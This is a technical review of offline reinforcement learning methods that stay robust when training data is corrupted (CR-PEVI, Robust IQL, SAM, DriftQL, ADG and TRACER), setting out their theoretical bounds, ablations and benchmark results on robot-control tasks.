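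Ye and colleagues present their corruption term as an improvement on the 2021 paper *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta/n}$. If $\zeta/n$ is 0.01, the square root is 0.1, ten times as large. But that bound applies when the data covers only the behaviour of a good policy. When the data covers everything, the 2021 paper already has a bound proportional to the share of corrupted records. The method for that case uses robust regression instead of uncertainty weights, and doesn't need that share as an input.

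The $d\zeta/n$ bound also requires full data coverage. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier results and lists the same bound for both papers under full coverage. Ye and colleagues have a version that requires coverage of only the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient depends on the weights. The clearest advance is therefore the extension to nonlinear functions.

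The two papers also measure corruption differently, one by $\zeta$ and the other by the share of corrupted records. Uncertainty weighting has the better guarantee when every reward is wrong by a tiny amount, because $\zeta$ can be small even though 100% of the records are corrupted. Robust regression has the better guarantee when a single reward is wrong by a million, because the share is tiny even though $\zeta$ is enormous.

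### What the guarantee assumes

CR-PEVI needs a known corruption level $\zeta$ to set both $\alpha$ and the confidence radius. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tune $\alpha$ instead. They also suggest a value of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, because in online problems this choice preserves the clean-data rate when $\zeta$ is at most about $\sqrt{n}$.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a two-action example to show that tuning can't fully replace knowing how much of the data is corrupted when the data lacks full coverage. Suppose the first action accounts for 10% of the records and has an average reward of 1, while the second has an average of 0.5. The first action is better if the data is clean, but its true average could be 0 if an adversary altered 10% of the records. A learner that trusts the data and picks the first action could therefore lose 0.5, while one that picks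 the second loses 0.5 if the data is clean. An online agent could find out which action is better by trying the first one more often.

**Bellman completeness** requires the class $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the exact result of one clean backup of any value function with values between 0 and 1. A broader class is more likely to meet this condition but has a larger covering number, which raises the noise term. The condition is hard to check for a neural network on a real task.

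Limiting values to between 0 and 1 also means a false next state can change a target by at most 1. The theory therefore does not cover the runaway value estimates that appeared when IQL trained with corrupted next states on Hopper.

**A well-explored dataset.** If two functions differ anywhere, they must also differ on average over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f - f')^2\big] \;\ge\; q \max_{s,a}\,(f - f')^2$$

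This fails if some action never appears in the dataset and two functions can differ on that action alone. But offline methods use pessimism because such actions exist.

The assumption also limits the effect of the weights. Ye and colleagues' proof shows that all the weights equal 1 when $\zeta$ is at most $H\sqrt{qn\ln N}$, which makes CR-PEVI's regression ordinary least squares. The weights change the fit only when corruption is heavier or when some records are much rarer than the assumption allows.

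The theorem covers false rewards and next states, but not false states or actions, which would make the weights wrong. It also guarantees little under corruption as heavy as in the benchmarks. Suppose each episode has 1,000 equal rewards that sum to 1, and an adversary flips the sign of 30% of them. Each of the 300 flips changes a reward by 0.002, so $\zeta/n$ is 0.6. With two or more features, $d\zeta/n$ exceeds 1, the most any policy can lose.

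### Pessimism with many features

CR-PEVI subtracts a separate penalty at every state and action. Tran and colleagues show that such penalties can become too large to give a useful guarantee, even on clean data. They consider linear problems with more features than samples, where only a few features matter and the data covers only the optimal policy.

The learner doesn't know which features matter, so to be safe it has to base the penalty for each state and action on the worst possible set of features for that pair. In an example from Tran and colleagues, every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A fixed set of ten features contains five ones on average, but a learner that can pick a new set for each state and action can nearly always find ten ones, which doubles the squared uncertainty. Tran and colleagues conclude that the resulting bound can be very loose, although they say this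 excess pessimism does no harm in problems with few features.

An alternative method fixes a policy first, then uses whichever critic consistent with the data gives that policy the lowest value in the initial state. It therefore doesn't need a pessimistic value for every state and action. The loss from corrupting a share $\epsilon$ of the trajectories is proportional to $\sqrt{k\epsilon}$, where $k$ is the number of features that matter. The total number of features enters the bound only through logarithms.

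These results show a weakness in the usual proof for value iteration, but they don't show that the algorithm learns a bad policy. They also concern the penalty rather than the weights. Tran and colleagues handle corruption with robust regression, so their work leaves open whether uncertainty weights would work with their critic.

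## How much of Robust IQL's resilience comes from its ensemble?

Robust IQL (RIQL) keeps IQL's imitation-based policy, but it normalises the states, replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, and takes a quantile of several critics instead of the minimum of two. RIQL scores much higher than IQL on corrupted data, but the ensemble seems to account for only part of the gain. The Huber loss, which doesn't need an ensemble, probably matters more.

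### A quantile instead of the minimum

RIQL trains $K$ critics, either 3 or 5 in the main experiments. One training step works like this:

1. Evaluate each recorded state and action with all $K$ critics, sort the estimates, and take the quantile at level $\alpha$, written $Q_\alpha(s,a)$.
2. Fit the state value $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of $Q_\alpha(s,a)$.
3. Move every critic towards the same target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, using the Huber loss.
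4. Train the policy to copy the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp\big(\beta\,(Q_\alpha(s,a) - V(s))\big)$, where $\beta$ is 3.

Suppose five critics estimate the value of a recorded action at 60, 85, 110, 150 and 170. The quantile at level 0 is the minimum, 60. At level 0.25 it is the second-lowest estimate, 85, and at level 0.5 it is the median, 110. Other levels interpolate between neighbouring estimates, so level 0.1 gives 70. With two critics, the quantile at level $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)$ times the lower estimate plus $\alpha$ times the higher one, so level 0 gives the ordinary two-critic minimum.

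If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected quantile is approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)(K-1) + 0.625}{K + 0.25}\right)\sigma$$

This holds when the level falls exactly on one critic's estimate. The table gives the resulting penalties as multiples of $\sigma$, interpolated for the other levels.

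| Critics | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |

RIQL's larger ensemble often makes it less pessimistic than IQL. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the ensemble size $K$ and the quantile $\alpha$ separately for each of the 24 settings in their main experiments. In 15 of them, RIQL's estimate is fewer standard deviations below the ensemble mean than the 0.59 of IQL's two-critic minimum.

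The quantile lowers $V$, and therefore the targets for preceding transitions, and reduces the weight of uncertain records when the policy learns. Suppose two records from the same state have the same mean estimate, but the critics' standard deviation is 0.2 for one and 1 for the other. With five critics, the more uncertain record gets 30% of the other's weight at a quantile level of 0.25 and 11% at a level of 0.1.

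RIQL applies its penalty to recorded actions, while EDAC applies its penalty to actions the policy chooses, but their critics can be much the same. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), which continues RIQL's training with new experience, uses EDAC's ensemble implementation, as RIQL does.

### Normalised states and the Huber loss

RIQL normalises each state variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps variables with large numerical ranges from dominating. Because corruption can affect states and next states separately, RIQL computes both statistics over all of them together. Earlier work found little benefit from normalisation on clean data, but Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most corrupted settings.

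The Huber loss applies to the difference $x$ between a critic's target and its current estimate:

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x| \le \delta \\[2mm] |x| - \dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x| > \delta \end{cases}$$

The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds 1 in size, so with $\delta = 1$, a target 60 away from the estimate has no more influence on it than a target 2 away.

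In the earlier example of two torques, 30% of A's targets were too high, which raised its estimate from 100 to 118, above B's 110. Neither pessimism nor uncertainty weighting corrected the choice. With the Huber loss and $\delta = 1$, a single critic's estimate $q$ for A settles where the gradients from the true and false targets balance, at $0.7(q - 100) = 0.3$. This gives $q$ of about 100.4, so the policy correctly picks B.

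The Huber loss can give biased estimates when outcomes really do vary. If an action earns 10 with a probability of 0.4 and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 4, but the Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ gives an estimate of about 0.67 because it treats the genuine successes as outliers. D4RL doesn't test randomness in depth, so the benchmark results provide little evidence about this weakness.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove that Huber regression, with a suitable $\delta$, converges to the correct values as the dataset grows, even if the errors in the targets have infinite variance. The proof assumes that the errors average to zero. Adversarial next states violate this assumption because the attacker picks states with low estimated values.

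The $\sqrt{\zeta/n}$ bound for IQL is also not evidence that the ensemble helps, because it covers only the imitation step. Corrupted states and actions add to $\zeta$ only through a logarithm.

### Gains over IQL

In the main experiments, RIQL averaged 60.0 under random corruption and 56.2 under adversarial corruption, compared with 43.6 and 33.1 for IQL. Each entry below is the mean over the three robots.

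| Corrupted element | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

False next states account for 59% of the total gain under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. RIQL isn't always the best method. With random errors in the actions, EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper and RIQL scored 90.6. With random errors in the states, behaviour cloning scored 33.4 on HalfCheetah and RIQL scored 27.3.

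RIQL also outperformed IQL with larger errors and with better data. At scale 2 on Walker2d and Hopper, RIQL averaged 71.6 to IQL's 46.6 under random corruption, and 46.6 to IQL's 20.8 under adversarial corruption. On randomly corrupted medium-expert data, RIQL averaged 95.3 and IQL 81.5. The extra critics added little training time, increasing an epoch on Hopper from 8.7 to 9.2 seconds.

However, part of RIQL's lead may come from tuning. Yang, Zhong and colleagues searched 24 combinations of $K$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ for each robot and type of corruption, but used the same $\beta$ and expectile for IQL throughout. A user who doesn't know which element is corrupted and can't test policies in a simulator couldn't tune RIQL this way.

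### What the ablations isolate

Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed Robust IQL's components one at a time to measure each one's contribution. They corrupted all four elements of the Walker2d and Hopper medium-replay data, each at a rate of 0.2 and a scale of 1. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them.

The version "without the quantile" still has an ensemble. In a follow-up that corrupts one element at a time, Yang, Zhong and colleagues specify that they replace the quantile with IQL's two-critic minimum. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of using a quantile instead of a minimum, not of using several critics instead of one.

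In the follow-up, the quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions than with corrupted rewards and next states. The Huber loss showed the opposite pattern, and normalisation helped with all four. So the quantile contributes least where RIQL's gain over IQL is largest.

RIQL's settings for false next states support this. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the median of five critics for Hopper. The median applies no penalty if the estimates are spread symmetrically. RIQL scored 51.5 there under random corruption and 65.7 under adversarial corruption, while IQL scored 1.3 under both. They also chose the median for false next states in all four antmaze datasets, where RIQL averaged 36.6 and IQL 18.1.

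Pessimism about uncertain records can't explain these gains. Dropping the minimum probably helped, since IQL also did better with one critic than with two on Hopper with false next states. The ensemble could still contribute, because a median of five critics may be steadier than a single estimate.

More pessimism did help when all four elements were corrupted. With $K = 5$ critics and $\delta = 1$, a quantile level of $\alpha = 0.1$ gave the best results. Increasing $K$ mattered more on Walker2d, and lowering $\alpha$ mattered more on Hopper.

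The results for $\delta$ are harder to interpret. A value of 1 generally worked best, and 0.1 gave scores closest to IQL's. Yang, Zhong and colleagues say 0.1 came closest because a small $\delta$ makes the loss resemble the squared loss. But under their formula, a small $\delta$ makes it resemble the absolute error, so either the explanation is wrong or the code differs from the formula.

### Robustness without a larger ensemble

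A method can withstand corruption without estimating uncertainty. Decision Transformer, which has no critics, averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption in the RIQL experiments. Both averages were below RIQL's, above IQL's, and far above those of EDAC and MSG. Uncertainty-weighted MSG averaged 34.0 and 20.0, respectively.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, by Le Xu and Jiayu Chen, changes only the optimizer. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the network's weights $\theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest:

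$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert}$$

SAM then computes the gradient at $\theta'$ and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from sharp minima. Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the network for $V$ and choose $\rho$ separately for each algorithm, robot and kind of attack.

They tested IQL and RIQL on medium-replay data from the three robots, with three random seeds. One set of experiments corrupted 30% of the states. The other corrupted states, actions and rewards together, each in 30% of transitions, but left the next states intact. The table averages the two sets.

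| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.47 | 22.45 |
| IQL with SAM | 44.40 | 36.03 |
| RIQL | 33.97 | 38.20 |
| RIQL with SAM | 39.47 | 40.09 |

In Xu and Chen's tests, RIQL without SAM had no advantage over IQL under random corruption. Even when only the states were corrupted, one of the two cases where the quantile is supposed to help most, RIQL averaged 33.5 and IQL 34.7. Yang, Zhong and colleagues had found RIQL about six points ahead in the same kind of test. The reversal comes from Hopper, where Xu and Chen measured 44.1 for RIQL and Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured 62.4. Neither result is precise with so few seeds, but the quantile's benefit against random state corruption looks fragile.

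Under adversarial corruption, RIQL kept a clear lead over IQL, but adding SAM to IQL closed 86% of the gap. About four fifths of that improvement came from Hopper, where IQL's score with three corrupted elements rose from 16.33 to 55.34, with a standard deviation of 27.87.

With SAM, IQL improved in all twelve settings, but RIQL got worse in four of its twelve. Xu and Chen's description of the gains as consistent therefore fits only IQL. In a separate test of RIQL on HalfCheetah with random errors in the states, the average score was 26.03 without SAM, 29.03 with SAM on the $V$ network, and 22.98 with SAM on the critics.

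These results show that a better-trained value function can do much of what RIQL's changes do. They don't show that critics' disagreement is unnecessary, because standard IQL also takes the minimum of two critics. The experiments also didn't corrupt next states, which is where RIQL gains most, so they don't test whether SAM could replace the Huber loss there.

### Random actions and Drift Q-Learning

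*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy near the data in a different way. Its algorithm, DriftQL, turns random noise into 32 candidate actions for each state. Training pulls every candidate towards the recorded action and pushes the candidates away from one another so they don't collapse onto one point. A separate term moves them towards actions with high estimated values. DriftQL uses the minimum of its two critics in the value targets.

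The corruption test used two tasks from OGBench, a newer collection of offline datasets: a robot arm moving a cube and a four-legged robot crossing a large maze. Houssaini and colleagues changed the data-collection rule so that random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the original actions. They averaged success rates over three checkpoints late in training.

On the cube task, DriftQL had the highest success rate at every level of corruption. On the maze, ReBRAC, which also keeps its policy near the recorded actions, did better at the lower levels, but DriftQL led at 40% corruption. On clean data, DriftQL succeeded in 93% of attempts at the cube task and 95% at the maze, compared with 92% and 91% for ReBRAC.

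This is weak evidence about corrupted records. If the robot carried out the random actions during collection, as the description suggests, the rewards and next states still match the recorded actions, so the dataset contains worse behaviour but no false records. Random errors in actions are also the corruption that EDAC withstands best on medium-replay data. Houssaini and colleagues don't compare DriftQL with EDAC, MSG or RIQL.

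### Repairing the dataset

All the methods so far train on the false records, even if they limit their influence. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, try to correct those records first. ADG uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, and works in three stages:

1. Train a diffusion model on the whole dataset, after adding enough noise to make clean and corrupted records look alike.
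2. Use that model to predict the noise in each record, and flag records where the prediction is large.
3. Train a second diffusion model on the unflagged records, and use it to repair the flagged ones.

The noise in the first stage keeps the model from learning the corruption as if it were real data. Suppose a state variable should be 1.0 but is recorded as 1.5. At one noise level, diffusion multiplies each value by 0.71 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The two values become 0.71 and 1.06 on average, a difference of only half a standard deviation. More noise would hide the error better but also erase more of the real information.

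ADG compares each record with the ones just before and after it, rather than relying on the critics' estimates. A robot's height can't jump far between two steps and then jump back, so a false reading stands out from the readings on either side. The method requires unbroken recordings. Liu and colleagues store each state only once, so their corruption resembles an ordinary sensor fault.

To see whether repairing corrupted records is better than deleting them, Liu and colleagues randomly corrupted the states in medium-replay data from the three robots. They trained five algorithms on the clean data, the corrupted data, the corrupted data with every false record removed, and the data that ADG had repaired. The algorithms were CQL, IQL, RIQL, Decision Transformer and a robust version of Decision Transformer.

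Even perfect deletion didn't fully restore performance, and it fell further short with only a tenth of the data. The two transformers did badly because deletion broke up the sequences they learn from. Repair with ADG was much better than perfect deletion for the transformers and about as good for CQL, IQL and RIQL, even though ADG has to identify the false records itself.

Repair improved RIQL, among other algorithms, so RIQL's quantile and Huber loss don't prevent all the damage from corruption. The comparison doesn't include SAC-N, EDAC or MSG. EDAC might benefit even more than RIQL, since it does very well on clean data but scores near zero when the states contain random errors.

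## How does TRACER use Bayesian inference to discount corrupted data?

Like RIQL, TRACER (Yang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) trains on the corrupted records. It keeps RIQL's policy step, Huber loss and ensemble quantile, but its critics learn a distribution of possible returns instead of an average. It also trains networks to predict parts of each record from the rest, and gives less weight to records whose return distributions are wider. On average, it beats RIQL by one or two points when one element of the data is corrupted and by about four points when all four elements are, but most of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

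### Posteriors and the evidence lower bound

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of something unknown before any evidence. Combining the prior with an observation gives the posterior, the updated probabilities. Suppose 30% of a dataset's records are corrupt, and an unusual reward appears in 10% of clean records and 40% of corrupt ones. The probability that a record has this reward is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. Corrupt records contribute 0.12 of that, so the posterior probability that a record with this reward is corrupt is 0.12/0.19, or about 63%.

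With many continuous unknowns, the sum becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. Variational inference instead takes a simple distribution $q(Z)$ over the unknowns $Z$ and adjusts it until it is close to the posterior $p(Z \mid X)$, where $X$ is the observation. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q - \ln p\big]$$

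This is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It still contains the unknown posterior, but minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which doesn't:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(X,Z) - \ln q(Z)\big] = \ln p(X) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z) \,\|\, p(Z \mid X)\big)$$

The evidence, $\ln p(X)$, does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence. In the example, the evidence is ln 0.19 = −1.661. Guessing a 50% chance of corruption gives an ELBO of −1.697, and changing the guess to 63% raises the ELBO to the evidence.

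The ELBO also equals

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(X \mid Z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z) \,\|\, p(Z)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the values that are likely under $q$ explain the observation, and the second measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. TRACER's losses build on this form.

### Learning a distribution of returns

If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, an ordinary critic learns only the average, 5. A TRACER critic learns the distribution of returns, $D(s,a,r)$, and represents it by its quantiles. The $r$ is the recorded reward, which the critic also takes as an input. The quantile at level $\tau$, written $D^\tau$, is the return that a share $\tau$ of the outcomes fall below. Here, the quantiles are 0 at levels below 0.5 and 10 at levels above it.

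Quantile regression learns these values by penalizing errors unequally. At level 0.9, it penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Minimizing the total penalty gives an estimate that only 10% of the targets exceed.

One training step works roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of transitions and 32 random levels $\tau$, and evaluate five critics at each level.
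2. Build value targets $r + \gamma Z^{\tau'}(s')$, where $Z(s')$ is a learned distribution of returns from the next state and $\tau'$ is another random level.
3. Move each critic's quantiles towards these targets, with a Huber version of the quantile loss.
4. At each level $\tau$, take RIQL's ensemble quantile over the five critics, and fit $Z^\tau(s)$ to an upper expectile of it.
5. Update the critics again with the prediction and consistency losses described below.
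6. Train the policy to copy recorded actions, with RIQL's exponential weights.

TRACER combines the 32 sampled returns into a single value for each action, which it uses to compute the policy weights. The published formula sums the returns instead of averaging them. In the policy step, this has the same effect as multiplying RIQL's parameter $\beta$ by 32, so it may be a notation error.

### Predicting one part of a record from the rest

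Three small networks, trained on the recorded values, each predict one element of a record by outputting the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

| Predicted element | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Action | Return distribution, state, reward, next state |
| Reward | Return distribution, state, action |
| State | Return distribution, action, reward |

TRACER then replaces one element at a time with a sample from its predicted distribution, and trains the critics to give a similar distribution of returns. If $\hat a$, $\hat r$ and $\hat s$ are the sampled values and $\ell$ is a measure of distance, this consistency loss is

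$$\ell\big(D(s,a,r),\, D_\theta(s,\hat a,r)\big) + \ell\big(D(s,a,r),\, D_\theta(s,a,\hat r)\big) + \ell\big(D(s,a,r),\, D_\theta(\hat s,a,r)\big)$$

where $D_\theta$ is the critic in training.

The consistency loss could help when a record contains a false action. Suppose a robot applied a torque of 0.5 but the record contains 0.9. The state, reward and next state are correct, and records with similar values for these have torques near 0.5, so the network predicts about 0.5. The loss then trains the returns for a torque of 0.5, which probably produced the outcome, towards this record's returns.

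The same loss may do harm when the recorded reward is false. If the true reward is 2 but the recorded one is −20, the network might correctly predict 2. The loss then pulls the returns for a reward of 2 towards a distribution that reflects the false −20.

The predictions also get worse when several elements are corrupted, because each network relies on the other elements being correct. With simultaneous corruption at a rate of 0.3, the state, reward and next state are all intact in only 0.7³, or 34%, of transitions.

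No network predicts the next state, and no term in the consistency loss replaces it. Yang, Wang and colleagues explain that treating next states the same way would require critics that take two more states, another action and another reward as inputs. Instead, next states affect the critics through the distribution $Z(s')$ in the value targets. The action predictor also takes the recorded next state as input. TRACER therefore adds little direct protection against dynamics corruption beyond RIQL's.

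### Weighting by entropy

TRACER assumes that corrupt records usually have more uncertain returns. It measures this uncertainty by differential entropy, which is larger for distributions that are more spread out:

$$H(p) = -\int p(x) \ln p(x)\, dx$$

A record's weight is $1/\exp(H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of its return distribution. If the returns are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\ln w$ and the weight is $1/w$. Stretching a distribution of any shape to twice its width adds $\ln 2$ to the entropy, which halves the weight. For evenly spread returns, doubling the width from 20 to 40 lowers the weight from 0.05 to 0.025.

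Ye and colleagues also reduce weights in proportion to uncertainty, but in practice they measure uncertainty by how much the critics disagree. TRACER measures the spread of returns within each critic's distribution, so a record can get a low weight even if all five critics agree. In the example with returns of 0 or 10, the critics could all predict the same wide spread even though none of the data is false.

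The published method doesn't actually halve the weight, for two reasons. One is the way it estimates entropy from 32 sampled quantiles. The probability density between two neighbouring quantiles is the gap between their levels divided by the gap between their returns. The published formula uses the gap between levels alone:

$$H \approx -\sum_n \hat\varsigma_n \,\big(D^{\varsigma_n} - D^{\varsigma_{n-1}}\big) \ln \hat\varsigma_n$$

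Here $\varsigma_n$ are the sampled levels in order, and $\hat\varsigma_n$ is the average of two neighbouring gaps between them. If the 32 levels are evenly spaced, each gap is about 1/33, and the formula gives about 0.106 times the range of the sampled returns. Doubling the range then doubles the estimate instead of adding 0.69.

The other reason is that TRACER divides the entropy by the mean of the sampled returns in the batch. If that mean is 100, two records whose returns have ranges of 40 and 80 have normalised entropies of about 0.042 and 0.085, which give weights of 0.96 and 0.92. Doubling the spread therefore lowers the weight by only 4%, whereas it would lower it by 35% if the batch mean were 10. If the batch mean were negative, records with wider distributions would get larger weights, the opposite of the intended effect. The code may differ from the formulas.

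The weight multiplies the prediction and consistency losses but, as Yang, Wang and colleagues describe it, not the quantile-regression loss, where false rewards and next states enter the value targets. Only the Huber loss limits their influence there. TRACER keeps every record with a positive weight, although *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* groups it with methods that try to identify and remove bad data.

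### How Bayesian is TRACER?

Yang, Wang and colleagues describe TRACER as using the whole dataset as observations to approximate the posterior of the action-value distribution. Their derivation runs the other way. It treats the return distribution as the observation, $X$, and the action as the unknown, $Z$, then repeats the argument for the reward and the state. For the action, the lower bound is

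$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\varphi}\big[\ln p_\theta(D \mid s,a,r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\varphi(a \mid D, s, \dots) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathcal B}(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $p_\varphi$ is the action predictor. The prior, $\pi_{\mathcal B}$, is the distribution of actions in the corrupted dataset, so it contains the false actions too.

Computing this divergence requires a formula for $\pi_{\mathcal B}$, but the dataset provides only samples from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore swap the two distributions, citing generalized variational inference, which allows losses and divergences other than the standard ones. The swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathcal B} \,\|\, p_\varphi)$, can be minimized using only samples, through ordinary supervised learning in which each network fits the recorded values by maximum likelihood. But the new objective is generally no longer a lower bound on the evidence,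 so improving it needn't bring any distribution closer to a true posterior.

TRACER then replaces the squared errors in these losses with Huber losses and multiplies the losses by the entropy weights, which moves it further from the original bound.

The Huber loss can help a network infer something close to the clean value if most similar records are clean. In a simple example, the true torque in some situation is always 0.5, but 30% of the records contain −0.5, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the false ones. A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood has a mean of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the loss instead applies the Huber formula to the plain error with a threshold of 0.1, the prediction is about 0.46. If most of the records were false in the same way, the network would learn the false value.

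Even a correct prediction has a limited effect because it is used only in the consistency loss. The value targets still use the recorded reward and next state, and the policy still copies the recorded action. Liu and colleagues instead repair the dataset.

TRACER also has no variable for whether a record is corrupt and never computes anything like the 63% in the earlier example. It mainly takes from Bayesian inference the idea of linking the elements of a record through the return distribution.

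### A bound that doesn't involve the new components

Yang, Wang and colleagues bound how much corruption can change the value distribution of the learned policy. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance by which returns must move to turn one distribution into the other. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the bound is

$$W_1 \le \frac{2M r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{1 - e^{-M\zeta/n}}$$

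where $r_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward, and $\zeta$, $n$ and $M$ are the cumulative corruption level, the number of transitions and a measure of coverage, as in the bound for IQL.

When corruption is light, the square root is close to $\sqrt{M\zeta/n}$, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of $M$, which makes TRACER's looser. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, TRACER's bound is informative only if $\zeta/n$ is below about $0.000025/M^3$, compared with $0.000025/M$ for IQL.

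The proof relies on the imitation step that TRACER shares with IQL and RIQL. It doesn't use the prediction networks, the consistency loss or the entropy weights, so it provides no evidence that they help. The entropy weights depend on the spread of returns, but the proof's central lemma replaces random returns with their expected values, so the proof gives little information about how corruption changes that spread.

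### Results with one false element

With 30% of one element corrupted at scale 1, TRACER averaged 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, slightly above RIQL in both. Each entry in the table is the mean over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper on medium-replay data.

| Corrupted element | RIQL, random | TRACER, random | RIQL, adversarial | TRACER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
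| State | 39.4 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Action | 72.7 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Reward | 70.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 57.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |

TRACER's lead comes entirely from its results on data with corrupted states or actions. It has no advantage when rewards are corrupted and is slightly behind when next states are corrupted. This fits the design, since TRACER has no network that predicts next states and its consistency loss may not help with corrupted rewards.

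TRACER had the best score of the eight methods in 7 of the 12 settings under each kind of corruption, counting one tie with RIQL. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed RIQL in 18 of the 24 settings, but two of those were ties, so it won 16 and lost 6.

Most of TRACER's wins over RIQL are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, which are averages over only four random seeds, and the reported error ranges overlap in 14 of the 16 wins. In the other two, TRACER scored 34.2 ± 0.9 against RIQL's 27.3 ± 2.4 on HalfCheetah with random errors in the states, and 64.5 ± 3.7 against 50.8 ± 7.6 on Hopper with adversarial errors in the states. The Hopper result accounts for 60% of TRACER's average lead under adversarial corruption. RIQL has two equally clear wins, both on HalfCheetah with false rewards.

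The RIQL scores are also identical to those Yang, Zhong and colleagues published, so they come from earlier runs. Small differences in code could therefore produce a lead of one or two points.

### Results with all four elements false

Yang, Wang and colleagues designed TRACER mainly for simultaneous corruption, where its lead is larger. The next table gives scores at a corruption rate of 0.3 and a corruption scale of 1, with the reported standard errors.

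| Robot | Corruption | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 24.82 ± 0.57 | 29.94 ± 1.00 | 33.04 ± 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 11.06 ± 0.45 | 17.85 ± 1.39 | 19.72 ± 2.80 |
| Walker2d | Random | 12.35 ± 2.03 | 17.42 ± 2.95 | 23.62 ± 2.33 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial | 16.61 ± 2.73 | 9.20 ± 1.40 | 17.21 ± 1.62 |
| Hopper | Random | 25.28 ± 15.34 | 22.50 ± 10.01 | 28.83 ± 7.06 |
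| Hopper | Adversarial | 19.56 ± 1.08 | 24.71 ± 6.20 | 24.80 ± 7.14 |
| Average | | 18.28 | 20.27 | 24.54 |

TRACER has the highest mean in all six settings, and its average is 4.27 points (21.1%) above RIQL's. If the errors are independent, that lead has a standard error of about 2.7, so it is only about 1.6 standard errors. The clearest gains over RIQL are on HalfCheetah under random corruption and on Walker2d under adversarial corruption. But RIQL did unusually badly in that Walker2d test, where TRACER beat plain IQL by only 0.6 points.

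These scores are also low in absolute terms. Behaviour cloning averaged 15.98, less than nine points behind TRACER.

On other datasets, TRACER's lead under random simultaneous corruption was much larger. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, TRACER scored 55.5 ± 2.9, RIQL 3.9 ± 1.8 and IQL 1.4 ± 0.3. On Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, TRACER scored 47.0 ± 6.6, RIQL 23.6 ± 4.3 and IQL 20.6 ± 3.4. These gaps are too large to be chance variation between seeds, and they are the best evidence that TRACER does something beyond what RIQL does.

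However, RIQL's scores depend heavily on its settings, and Yang, Wang and colleagues don't report how they chose those settings for these datasets. They also leave out behaviour cloning, so the results don't show whether TRACER does better here than copying the recorded actions.

On two antmaze datasets with a corruption rate of 0.2, TRACER scored 7.5 ± 3.7 and 6.6 ± 1.4, while IQL and RIQL both scored 0. TRACER's policy reached the goal occasionally, but too rarely to be of much use.

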